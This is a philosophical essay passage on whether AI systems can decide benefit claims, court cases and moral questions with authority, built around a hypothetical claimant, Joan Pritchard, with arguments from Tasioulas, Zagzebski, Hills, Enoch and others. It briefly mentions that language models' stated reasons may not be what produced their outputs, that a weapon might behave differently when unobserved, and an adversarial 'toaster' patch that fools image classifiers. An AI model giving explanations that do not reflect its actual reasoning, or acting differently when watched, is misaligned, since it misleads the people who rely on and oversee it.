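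His argument also does not support the understanding condition. He grants that a machine might fully understand the meaning of its judgments, be conscious and be open to inspection, but argues that it would still fail. A printed checklist understands nothing, yet a refusal based on it can cite a rule. His condition concerns the operative reason for a decision, and a decider could meet it without understanding that reason.

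His conclusion is also easy to get round, because he asks so little of a rationale. He exempts traffic lights and breathalysers on the grounds that they make no legal demands themselves. The law demands that drivers stop, and the red light is only a condition in that demand. But suppose Parliament enacted that any claim the model scores below 40 fails. An officer could then tell Pritchard that she gets nothing because a rule requires it. The rule would be terrible, but even a terrible rule meets his standard for a rationale. The model would in effect decide every claim while having the legal status of a breathalyser. He could block this by demanding a better rationale, but some human judgments would then fail too.

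### Whether the rationale belongs to the judge or the opinion

A language model can attach a persuasive legal opinion to its ruling. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who would assess AI judges by their opinions alone, requires only that the reasons in the opinion support the result, whether or not they produced it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a bystander could write a good justification for the Martian's ruling, but that justification would not be the basis of the ruling. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, calls a justification that played no causal part "a fool's gold version" of what the law requires. His example is Lex Machina, a program that reportedly predicts the winners of patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. If a court used it to decide cases, somebody could still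 write an opinion in the language of patent law, but the decisions would not be based on patent law.

Legal practice partly supports both sides. Later courts follow the reasons in the published opinion, whatever the judge was actually thinking. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote in 1929 that judges decide by hunch and work out the reasoning afterwards, and nobody concluded that his judgments were void. But if a judge takes a bribe, a higher court will set the judgment aside however good the opinion is, which shows that a bad operative reason can make a decision defective. Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs the stronger claim that a decision is also defective if it has no normative operative reason.

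He defends the stronger claim by pointing to hard cases, in which several outcomes would be justifiable and none is right in advance. An outcome in such a case is right partly because of the process that reached it. People can defend weighing reasons as better than the alternatives, but they can't defend following correlations in that way, even if a plausible opinion comes with every ruling. This argument is good for the cases that reach appeal courts but weaker for a claim like Pritchard's, where the right answer depends mostly on how far she can walk, which is the same whoever decides.

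Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a full review by a human judge, to supply the missing rationale, would make the AI judge redundant. He thinks limiting reviews to appeals would not help, since every loser could appeal on the ground that the ruling lacked a rationale. That may be true of lawsuits, which nearly always have a loser. But a benefits department could let a model award claims and have an officer decide afresh every claim the model would refuse. Successful claimants would have little reason to complain, and the model would still save a good deal of work.

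### Soldiers who act for the wrong reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, had already made a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, they wanted an objection that would survive better technology. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) says they thought the existing objections were too contingent.

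Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. The war happens to be just and he kills only legitimate targets, so his conduct is faultless, but most people would still object to sending him. They would also hesitate to send a sociopath who follows the rules of war perfectly but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, because they think a machine cannot take anything to count in favour of an act and so cannot act for a reason. They treat this as a serious objection to such weapons, but one that could be outweighed if the weapons behaved much better than soldiers do.

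On their view, a landmine that could tell soldiers from children is open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They accept this and reply that sparing the children could outweigh the objection, but it is odd that a landmine's ability to spare children would expose it to the objection at all.

A deeper problem is that the soldiers may trouble us for reasons that don't apply to machines. The racist acts from hatred, and we suspect that the sociopath would behave very differently if nobody were watching. A weapon has no hatred, and its makers can at least test whether it behaves differently when unobserved. The commander who sends it may also have excellent reasons. Similarly, an officer who rightly refuses Pritchard, but does so out of contempt for people on benefits, arguably wrongs her. A model that rightly refuses her feels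 no contempt, so if she still has a complaint, it must be that someone owed her more than a decision made without contempt.

### Someone to stand behind the decision

The department might owe her a person who takes responsibility for what the letter says. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reach this conclusion in *The Testimony Gap* using the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. On this theory, someone who asserts a claim commits to defending it, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old says the house is on fire without asserting it, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to leave.

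Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines cannot assert anything either, and that their outputs justify a belief or an action only when a person vouches for them. They compare an AI system to a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. So when Pritchard gets a letter stating that she can walk 50 metres, somebody at the department has to be asserting it. If she disputes the claim and the officer replies only that it came from the model, the officer has excused herself without supporting the claim.

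The best objection also comes from the parrot example. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can from a photocell. So the squawk is evidence whether or not the parrot can answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the listener vouches for the parrot by relying on it, and they concede that a person of sound judgment may be entitled to vouch for a machine after observing that it is reliable over time. But then vouching adds little to reliability as a ground for belief, though it does give others a person to question and blame. That matters more when the output takes away somebody's income than when it reports a colour.

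One can also doubt that machines will always be beyond blame. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation is that machines lack expressive faces and bodies, so we could never tell a machine's remorse from its irritation, but they admit that this is controversial. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that military robots will sometimes mistake friends for enemies, and argues that engineers therefore have reason to build robots that respond appropriately to blame. A robot that reliably corrected itself would give us part of what we want from a responsible agent, though it would not give an injured person the sense that anyone was sorry.

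Tasioulas argues that an AI judge would lack answerability even if it applied the law and its legal reasons really did produce its rulings, as they might in an old-fashioned program built from explicit rules. A human judge can commit herself to the legal system, to keeping her decisions in line with the law, and to the particular decision she makes. Because she could have decided otherwise, the litigants can hold her answerable for it. For this reason, even a litigant who expects to lose may want a day in court. The designers and officials behind an AI system are answerable only in a diffuse way, to everyone it affects, and none of them has decided the particular case and committed to the result.

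But governments already separate answering for a decision from making it. A benefits minister answers for decisions on files that no minister has opened, and the official who defends a refusal at an appeal is often not the officer who made it. Pritchard might gain more from an official who has read her file, can reopen the claim and must respond to her arguments than from an original decider who made 60 decisions that day and can't remember hers. Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares machines with idealised judges. He replies that human judging at least makes real answerability possible, and so gives people something to hope for. That is a reason to improve human offices, but it gives little to a claimant whose own officer paid her no attention. Tasioulas would weigh answerability against accuracy and speed in each setting, and does not claim that it always matters more.

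### Judges who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that decisions in a democracy should be made by people who could themselves be affected by such decisions, so that everyone's role could in some meaningful sense be reversed. Its main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. The paper accepts that courts might be ready for robot judges when there are also robot defendants.

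Tasioulas values something similar, which he calls reciprocity. Citizens guide their conduct by the law, officials apply the same law, and each side recognises the other as capable of reasoning about it. He illustrates this with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. Those who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing, while those who treat free citizens discuss the illness and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas requires judge and citizen to share a capacity to reason, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require them to share a vulnerability. A judge too rich ever to need benefits could share a claimant's capacity to reason without sharing much of the claimant's vulnerability.

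Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that reversible roles may be necessary while judges are human, but argues that reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end could be restraint, since a human judge who might someday stand trial has a motive not to be cruel. A machine with no tendency toward cruelty may not need that motive. Human judges' roles are also not always reversible. A judge who hears asylum claims in her own country would almost never have to make one there, yet few people would say that this alone deprives her rulings of authority.

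In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that reversible roles encourage mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Whether that is true depends on what they count as mercy. As Tasioulas points out, legal rules can themselves be merciful, for example when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency, and a machine could apply such a guideline. But it couldn't spare someone out of the knowledge that it might have done the same.

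### Statutes, juries and lotteries

If every binding decision needed a decider with a rationale, the authority of statutes would be in doubt. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets computers decide benefit claims. Suppose one member of Parliament voted for it to save money, another to speed up payments, and a third only to obey the party whips. The Act is still law, even though no one person held all the reasons for it and some of the votes had little to do with its merits. So a directive can bind people without anyone having a unified rationale for it. But an official who applies the statute to a particular person still needs reasons. A legislature may choose among many acceptable rules, whereas the officer who handles Pritchard's claim has to apply the one it chose.

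Juries are closer to the case of AI because they decide about individuals and usually give no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this is the only objection he may still need to worry about, and sketches three replies without fully defending them. One is that juries settle questions of fact, which don't need a normative rationale. He recognizes that this reply would allow AI jurors and thinks that might be tolerable. It would also allow much more, because the main question in Pritchard's case, whether she can walk 50 metres on most days, is also a question of fact.

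Another reply is that each juror votes for reasons, even though the jury gives none. (The third reply also relies on jurors having their own reasons, which a judge can at least try to reconstruct when later explaining the verdict.) But individual reasons don't always combine into a collective one. Suppose three people hear Pritchard's appeal. To win, she must show that she can't walk 50 metres on her bad days and that her bad days outnumber her good ones.

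| Panel member | Can't walk 50 metres on bad days? | Mostly bad days? | Allow the appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Disability specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The appellant loses by two votes to one, although a majority of the judges agrees with her on each point. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The judges share no reason for dismissing the appeal, yet the dismissal could still bind her. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests that the law might relax the requirement for a rationale here, or ascribe a fictional one to the group, as it ascribes intentions to companies. But if the law can ascribe a fictional rationale to a group, he needs to explain why it could not ascribe one to a machine.

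His best answer is that real reasons lie behind the jury's fiction. In 1994, England's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in a murder case after jurors had used a Ouija board in their hotel to consult one of the victims. The jury didn't have to explain its verdict, but it still couldn't base the verdict on just anything. Judges don't ask jurors for their reasons because they assume that jurors have listened to the evidence and argued about it. A department that wanted the same trust for a model would need some other ground for assuming that the model had based its output on the right things.

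In a fair lottery, nobody has a reason for the particular result. Suppose the department has 1,000 places on a rehabilitation course and 5,000 people who need one equally. It draws names, and Pritchard's doesn't come up. No one judged that she should go without, but she has no claim to a winner's place. The department chose a lottery because the claims were equal and there were too few places. The result is binding even though no one had a reason for picking those particular names, which suggests that people could likewise have good reasons for adopting an AI system that has none of its own.

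But a lottery has that authority only in the right setting. In 1982, the New York judge Alan Friess tossed a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence, and the state later barred him from judicial office, partly for this. Either sentence would have been lawful, but his job was to choose between them on the merits. Pritchard's benefit claim is even less suitable for a draw, since the law gives the money to everyone who meets the test. A draw is also fair partly because nothing about the people in it affects the result, whereas the scoring model lowered Pritchard's score because she mentioned that she drives to work.

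## Deferring to an AI system as one defers to an expert

Someone who only wants to know what is true may not need a decider who acts for reasons. Patients reasonably accept diagnoses from doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow. If a benefits officer can take a specialist's word about Joan Pritchard's spine, perhaps she can also take an accurate model's output. The model would then have theoretical authority, but the decision about the money would still be the officer's.

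### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends this kind of deference by adapting Raz's account of practical authority to belief. She argues that an expert's belief can pre-empt the listener's own reasons, so a patient who treats a cardiologist as an authority doesn't weigh the cardiologist's opinion against what she read online. The patient is justified in deferring if she conscientiously judges for herself that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing the cardiologist than by working it out alone, or, in a second version, that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection. Zagzebski therefore holds that deferring is compatible with governing one's own mind.

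The argument starts from self-trust. People can't show that their own senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so they have to trust them. Other people have similar faculties, so it would be inconsistent to give their beliefs no weight, and some of them are better placed to find the truth. Extending trust from oneself to others relies on a similarity that a scoring model lacks. But deferring to a superior source seems to require only that the source be right more often, which a machine can be. Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, but thinks people can have a stronger kind of authority, because theirs involves mutual trust.

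McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that anyone can have authority over another person without telling them something. In one of Zagzebski's examples, someone looking for a lecture room follows a group of people who are going to the lecture. Their route is a good reason to go the same way, but McMyler thinks they aren't exercising authority, just as a good gardener isn't when a neighbour copies her techniques.

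Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, suggests a way to tell whether a speaker is inviting this kind of belief. Someone who merely supplies good evidence can criticise the listener for failing to weigh the other evidence, but someone who says "Trust me" can't. Chatbot companies usually warn users that the answers may be wrong and tell them to check anything important. By Keren's test, the companies are supplying evidence and declining to be trusted, however their users treat the answers.

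### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Raz, who imagined an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All the investor knows about a financial adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. If he sometimes follows his own view when they disagree, he does no better in those cases than he would alone, so he can match her record only by always following her. Zagzebski thinks the same holds for beliefs.

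Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time about whether patients have a certain disease, a system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 patients, both are right for 72 and both are wrong for 2. Only the system is right for 18 and only the doctor is right for 8, so they disagree on 26. If the doctor always defers, she is right for 90 patients. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she is right for 72 + 9 + 4 = 85.

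But Raz's investor knows nothing else about the shares, whereas the doctor may know more about the patient. Perhaps the system has only a scan, and she knows that an old operation left a scar in that area. Suppose she can pick out a quarter of her disagreements with the system, and she is right in 80% of that quarter. She is then right in 5.2 of those 6.5 cases, and the system is right in 16.7 of the other 19.5. If she overrides it only in the cases she picks out, her decisions are correct for 72 + 5.2 + 16.7 = 93.9 patients, which is better than always deferring.

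A doctor who overrides the system does harm if she can't tell which cases to override. If she overrode it in a random quarter of their disagreements, she would be right about only 87.5 patients on average. Overriding helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides, and feeling sure is poor evidence that she is. A hospital could check by recording her overrides and comparing them with later test results.

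It also matters whether the system's errors are independent of the doctor's. A system trained on doctors' diagnoses might repeat many of their mistakes. In the extreme case, the doctor also misdiagnoses every patient the system misdiagnoses. They would then disagree about only ten patients, and the system would be right about all ten.

Keren objects that the share example leaves out an option. The investor either sells or doesn't, but a believer can also suspend judgment. The doctor could do so whenever she and the system disagreed:

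| What the doctor does when they disagree | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows the system half the time | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Overrides it only in the quarter she can pick out | 93.9 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Suspends judgment | 72 | 2 | 26 |

Suspending judgment avoids eight false beliefs that always deferring would produce, but it gives up 18 true ones. It is worth doing only if a false belief is more than 2.25 times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgment, and that the listener should then do the same. She agrees that people who hate error more than they love truth have reason to suspend judgment more often. How much her reply helps with AI depends on whether the system reports its uncertainty accurately.

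Suspending judgment is also less useful to someone who has to act. The doctor can order another test, but an officer who leaves Pritchard's claim undecided in effect doesn't pay her.

It is also not enough for a source to be more reliable than the listener. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he is very likely to be wrong about some question and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Believing Sue may be the best method Al has, but he would have no good answer if someone asked how he knew. Zagzebski grants that her first justification needs qualifying in such cases. A department that showed only that its model was more accurate than its officers would face the same difficulty if the officers were inaccurate enough.

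### Whether an authority has to understand

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald starts from cases in which people defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. He treats anything as an authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough that a person ought to believe accordingly. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age.

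The objection has some force, since nobody would say that someone counting a tree's rings is deferring to the tree. But a forester who guesses that an oak is 90 years old and then counts 140 rings ought to drop the guess altogether. Pre-emption requires exactly this, and it doesn't depend on the oak understanding anything.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that high accuracy does not make a system an expert, because expertise requires a relation to understanding, and intellectual abilities, that AI systems lack. But they also argue that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two together can become both an expert and an authority. The doctor who overrides the system only in the quarter of disagreements where it is wrong might be an example, since she and the system together are right more often than either alone. The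 University of Zurich's IBME, in *New Publication*, summarizes the view as allowing AI itself only weak authority, in certain contexts.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the comparison with experts is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which it might be without being an expert. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell would keep the old definitions and treat a system as if it were a human witness wherever the differences don't affect the question. For instance, a layperson choosing between two systems that disagree could ask which has the better record, what biases each has, and whether others agree with each one, as she would with two human experts.

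Keren offers a more substantial reason to think that an authority needs reasons of its own. Unlike a legislature, which can create a duty to drive on the left, an expert can't create a good reason to believe that a patient has cancer. She can only pass on the good reasons she already has. If a system has no reasons, it has nothing to pass on. But the hospital's evidence that the system is right 90% of the time still gives the doctor a reason of her own. The system might then be excellent evidence without being an authority in Keren's sense, and the doctor's chance of being right would be the same whether or not it counted as one.

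So the case for making understanding a condition of theoretical authority looks weak. Understanding still helps with unusual cases. A specialist who understands why a shadow on a scan suggests a tumour can see why an old scar changes what the shadow suggests, and can say what would change her mind. A system with the same ability would give its users better grounds for relying on it in cases where it has little track record.

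### When to withhold deference

Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* raises three objections to pre-emption, and he thinks each is stronger against AI systems than against human experts. The first is that an authority may not have considered everything the listener knows. Users who have seen a system succeed many times may assume that it has considered their own reasons, when its only input is the scan.

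Pre-emption can also trap people in a community with bad authorities, because it requires them to set aside the doubts that might get them out. They can sometimes recognise a bad human authority by contradictions or breaches of professional standards. An AI system may show no hesitation and may also select what its users see. Lange also objects that people who pre-empt give up their own grounds for belief. A human expert usually has reasons that others can partly reconstruct, whereas an opaque system may supply only a result, leaving the doctor with a diagnosis and no reasoning to support it.

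These objections apply better to a scoring model than to a language model, which can express doubt, answer questions and offer reasons. But the experiments on faithfulness suggest that the reasons a language model offers may not be the ones that produced its output, so we should not rely too much on this difference.

On Lange's own "total evidence" view, an output is a strong reason that joins the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

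- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. How useful Lange's conditions are depends on the information the user has. In Pritchard's case, an officer who knew that the scanner had jammed would have a reason to look again, because the model had never received the missing page. The effect of the remark about driving would be another reason, but she could learn of it only if the engineers had rerun the file.

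The view is also closer to pre-emption than it sounds. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. Pre-emptionists can also let people stop deferring to an authority who has clearly gone wrong, such as a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The two sides differ mainly over the doctor with a weak hunch about an ordinary patient. The diagnosis example suggests that she should ignore the hunch unless her hunches have a good record.

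Lange's better argument against routine pre-emption is that experts who always defer may lose their skills. The doctor in the example adds 3.9 correct diagnoses per 100 patients because she can recognise cases that the system gets wrong. If she stops reading scans herself, she may lose that ability, and people might not notice when a new type of scanner takes the system outside its validated domain. This argument supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for authority, although some medical imaging systems come close.

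### Trust among scientists

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque systems break the chain of trust on which science depends. Research teams divide their work so finely that often no member can check all of it. A biologist may rely on a colleague's statistics without being able to redo them. Many philosophers think that this takes trust rather than just reliance. Trust can be betrayed, for example by a colleague who fakes data. A climber only relies on a rope, and is disappointed but not betrayed if it snaps.

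Relying on an instrument is consistent with this account as long as somebody understands the instrument. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the people who built it. But nobody, including the developers, can fully follow how a large machine-learning system reaches its result, so Koskinen thinks nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. She gives the example of a small, garish patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2017. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labeled the picture a toaster almost regardless of what else was there, and the reason was not entirely clear.

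Scientists trust one another even though human minds are opaque too. Koskinen responds that science accepts their claims because of the public justification they must give, not the private thinking behind them. Others can examine that justification, and it need not match how the scientist reached the claim. When the output of an opaque system is itself the evidence, there may be no separate justification to examine.

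In reply, Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* points to AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Nobody can trace how it arrives at a particular structure, but scientists can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured. Ortmann argues that scientists need good evidence that the system is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly, but they don't need anyone who understands its inner workings. They still ultimately rely on people, who vouch for the testing rather than the mechanism.

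This reply seems right for the predictions that have been tested. But Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly don't test AlphaFold's predictions and instead take them at face value for further modelling. In drug discovery, for example, the experiments come much later. These scientists assume that the untested proteins are enough like the tested ones, and the testers can't vouch for that just by having done their own work well.

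Testing also doesn't resolve one of Koskinen's worries. Scientists have to trust their colleagues to make acceptable value judgments, such as how to weigh one kind of error against another. A hospital can measure how many healthy patients a system would send for surgery and how many sick ones it would send home, but somebody still has to decide which mistake is worse.

### Computer-checked proofs

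Koskinen sees no problem if an opaque system only suggests an idea and people justify it without relying on such a system. Some mathematics from 2026 comes very close to this. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

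In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every definition and step in a formal language such as Lean. A checking program then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The part that does the testing is small, specialists can inspect it, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof.

The theorem therefore holds whether or not the agents understood number theory. The proof would be just as good if they had hit on the same steps by chance. They don't need a good track record either. A system that wrote a thousand bad proofs for every good one could still be useful, because the checker would reject the bad ones. The check gives mathematicians their reason to believe the theorem, even if they know nothing about its author.

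The check can even be better than the word of human experts. Mathematicians had relied on a human proof of about 15,000 pages for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, working under the company's staff, wrote a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

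People still have to trust the checker, and someone has to make sure the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that month, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a heavily AI-assisted proof that month, showing that this can happen with no outside force. A checker can confirm both proofs, but a person has to read the statements to see that they are different theorems.

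### Why a conference wants a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require a video of an author explaining each paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee isn't trying to keep AI out, since the rules let both authors and reviewers use it. If truth were all that mattered, a conference could accept a checked proof of an important theorem without caring what its author understood.

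For a paper without a checked proof, the video may help catch mistakes, since an author who can't explain an argument is less likely to have noticed a hole in it. But the rule also covers checked proofs, where it must serve another purpose.

One purpose is to make sure that somebody learns from the proof. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) recounts how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP that month. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, implies that certain quantities are far harder to compute than others that look similar. A Lean proof gives everyone a reason to believe the conjecture, but readers may still not see which idea made the proof work or where else they could use it. Someone who can explain the proof can teach it to students and try the idea on another problem.

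The rule also discourages authors from wasting reviewers' time. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), showed 1,665 papers, far more than either of the previous two conferences received. Authors may submit at most five papers, and their names are public. Having to explain each paper on camera gives them another reason not to submit work they haven't mastered.

*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Universities hire mathematicians partly to teach and to have new ideas, and a true theorem under a candidate's name is no longer good evidence that the candidate can do either.

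A video is an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question. But even if an author failed a perfect test, mathematicians should still believe the checked theorem.

### Decisions without a proof checker

Some practical outputs allow a similar check. A clerk can add up a payment again, and a head teacher can see whether a timetable puts one teacher in two rooms at once. A biopsy can usually settle whether a system was right about a tumour. Pritchard's claim is harder to check, because somebody would have to observe how far she walks over several weeks. That would take at least as much work as deciding the claim carefully.

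The department could instead test the model. If specialists examined 1,000 randomly chosen claimants and found that the model was right about 990 of them, that would be a strong reason to believe the model's output in an ordinary case. But the specialists would have examined other people's claims, whereas a proof checker examines the particular proof. The model could still be wrong to refuse Pritchard's claim, and if her condition is unusual, the chance of that could be much higher than 1%.

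Errors in many decisions are also hard to detect. A bank can count the loans that went bad but doesn't learn which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that refuses too many people may seem better than it is. Similarly, a court that holds a defendant until trial doesn't learn whether he would have turned up. A benefits department hears about wrongful refusals mainly from people who appeal, and some of the people it wrongly refuses will be too ill to appeal.

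Further testing could not settle some decisions. The department refuses claims that score below 40. If it lowered the threshold to 30, Pritchard would get her money, along with some other people who meet the legal test and some who don't. Specialists could estimate how many of each there would be, but they could not work out from the model's accuracy how many wrongful awards the department should accept to spare one disabled person a wrongful refusal.

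## Deferring to an AI system on moral questions

The argument for following whichever adviser has the better record doesn't depend on the subject, so it should apply to moral questions too. Yet many philosophers who would take an expert's word about a scan think there is something wrong with taking anyone's word about right and wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but if she simply takes the friend's word on whether eating meat is wrong, she seems to have skipped some thinking she should have done herself.

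Benefits officers have to answer moral questions too. Suppose Joan Pritchard sends in her appeal nine days late because her father had a stroke and she spent two weeks at his bedside. The department accepts late appeals from people with a reasonable excuse. An officer can check when the father went into hospital, but must also judge how much the department could fairly expect of Joan during those two weeks. The officer could ask the department's language model and accept whatever answer it gives.

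### The pessimists' argument

Philosophers who object to moral deference are called pessimists. Hills, the best known of them, rejects some simple explanations of what is wrong with it. One is that there is no moral knowledge for a friend to pass on, but in that case people should stop making moral judgments altogether rather than make them alone. Another is that reliable moral advisers may be hard to find, but people's own moral judgment may be unreliable too, so this doesn't explain why it seems important to think the matter through oneself.

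Hills's own explanation is that deference doesn't give people moral understanding, by which she means the abilities to follow, give and extend explanations of why something is right or wrong. A colleague can pass on the belief that an excuse is reasonable just by saying so, but the officer has to develop these abilities through practice. Without them, the officer won't know what to do about the next late appeal. She will also have done the right thing without responding to what makes it right. Hills thinks such an act lacks moral worth even if the motive is good, as when a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right.

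This objection applies even when the advice is true and the listener knows the adviser is reliable, so making the model more accurate would not answer it.

In 2009, Hills wrote that it was "unacceptable" for adults capable of moral thought to refuse to think for themselves, but by 2013 she held that deferring was usually less than ideal but not always wrong. In her analogy, a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't imitate her. Similarly, some people with poor moral understanding would do better to find a good adviser and do what the adviser says. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) takes a similar view, that the value of understanding makes testimony second best but gives no one a reason to ignore testimony.

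### When someone else pays for the mistake

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) denies that moral deference poses any special problem. In one of her everyday examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They know that their own interests may bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Hills would allow them to use the friend's answer to guide their own reflection, but Sliwa points out that perhaps they should avoid reflecting further, because it gives them a chance to talk themselves out of good advice.

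Sliwa thinks the troubling cases of moral deference have other explanations. One is ignorance of something obvious. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child has something wrong with him, but given his ignorance, he is right to ask. Another is controversy. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so a friend's opinion is a poor guide, just as one art expert's opinion is when experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet. The last is a bad motive, as when a woman always asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her afterwards.

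An officer could have the same motive for consulting a model. The problem of controversy also applies to AI. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. The ethicist scored the possible responses to each case against four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program needed one answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would predict what its trainer would have advised. Language models learn from far more people, but when those people disagree, a single confident answer still hides the disagreement.

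Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further than Sliwa and argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer. According to the abstract of *Moral Deference*, the argument is that people must minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, which can require deferring to a moral expert who is less likely to be mistaken.

This argument is especially strong when someone else would suffer from the mistake. Suppose an officer knows that she wrongly rejects 12 out of every 100 good excuses, and that a colleague wrongly rejects four. If she insists on judging for herself, eight more people out of every 100 with good excuses will lose their appeals. She may become a better judge of excuses in time, but it is hard to see why those eight should lose their appeals so that she can learn. Hills's considerations are mainly about the character and actions of the person deciding,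 and a claimant has little reason to care whether the officer's act had moral worth.

Enoch still thinks that moral deference is "fishy", and explains this partly by the emotions that go with moral judgment. We want the officer to respond to Pritchard's distress itself, not just to an expert's judgment that the excuse is good. Enoch also observes that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence on a moral question, whether or not it comes from a person. An unexplained answer from a model is a clear example of such evidence. That unease is a reason to want an explanation, but it doesn't remove the duty to avoid wronging people.

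The weak point is the word "knows", because the officer can compare her record with her colleague's only if she can tell which excuses really were good. A hospital can check diagnoses against biopsies, but the department can check excuses only against other people's judgments. If it collects enough of those judgments to test the model, it has already done a good deal of moral thinking.

### Which of them has to understand

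The pessimists' argument supports a demand that the person advised understand, rather than the adviser. Hills's objection would remain even if the friend understood the ethics of eating meat perfectly, because the person asking still wouldn't. Enoch's argument requires neither of them to understand, only that the adviser be more reliable and that there be good reason to think so.

The reverse is also possible, when a source that understands nothing helps a person understand. A new officer could learn a lot about excuses by working through a printed list of questions, such as whether Pritchard could have sent the form from the hospital, whether anyone else could have sent it for her, and how soon she acted once she was home. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether the reasoning behind moral advice is valid does not depend on where it came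 from.

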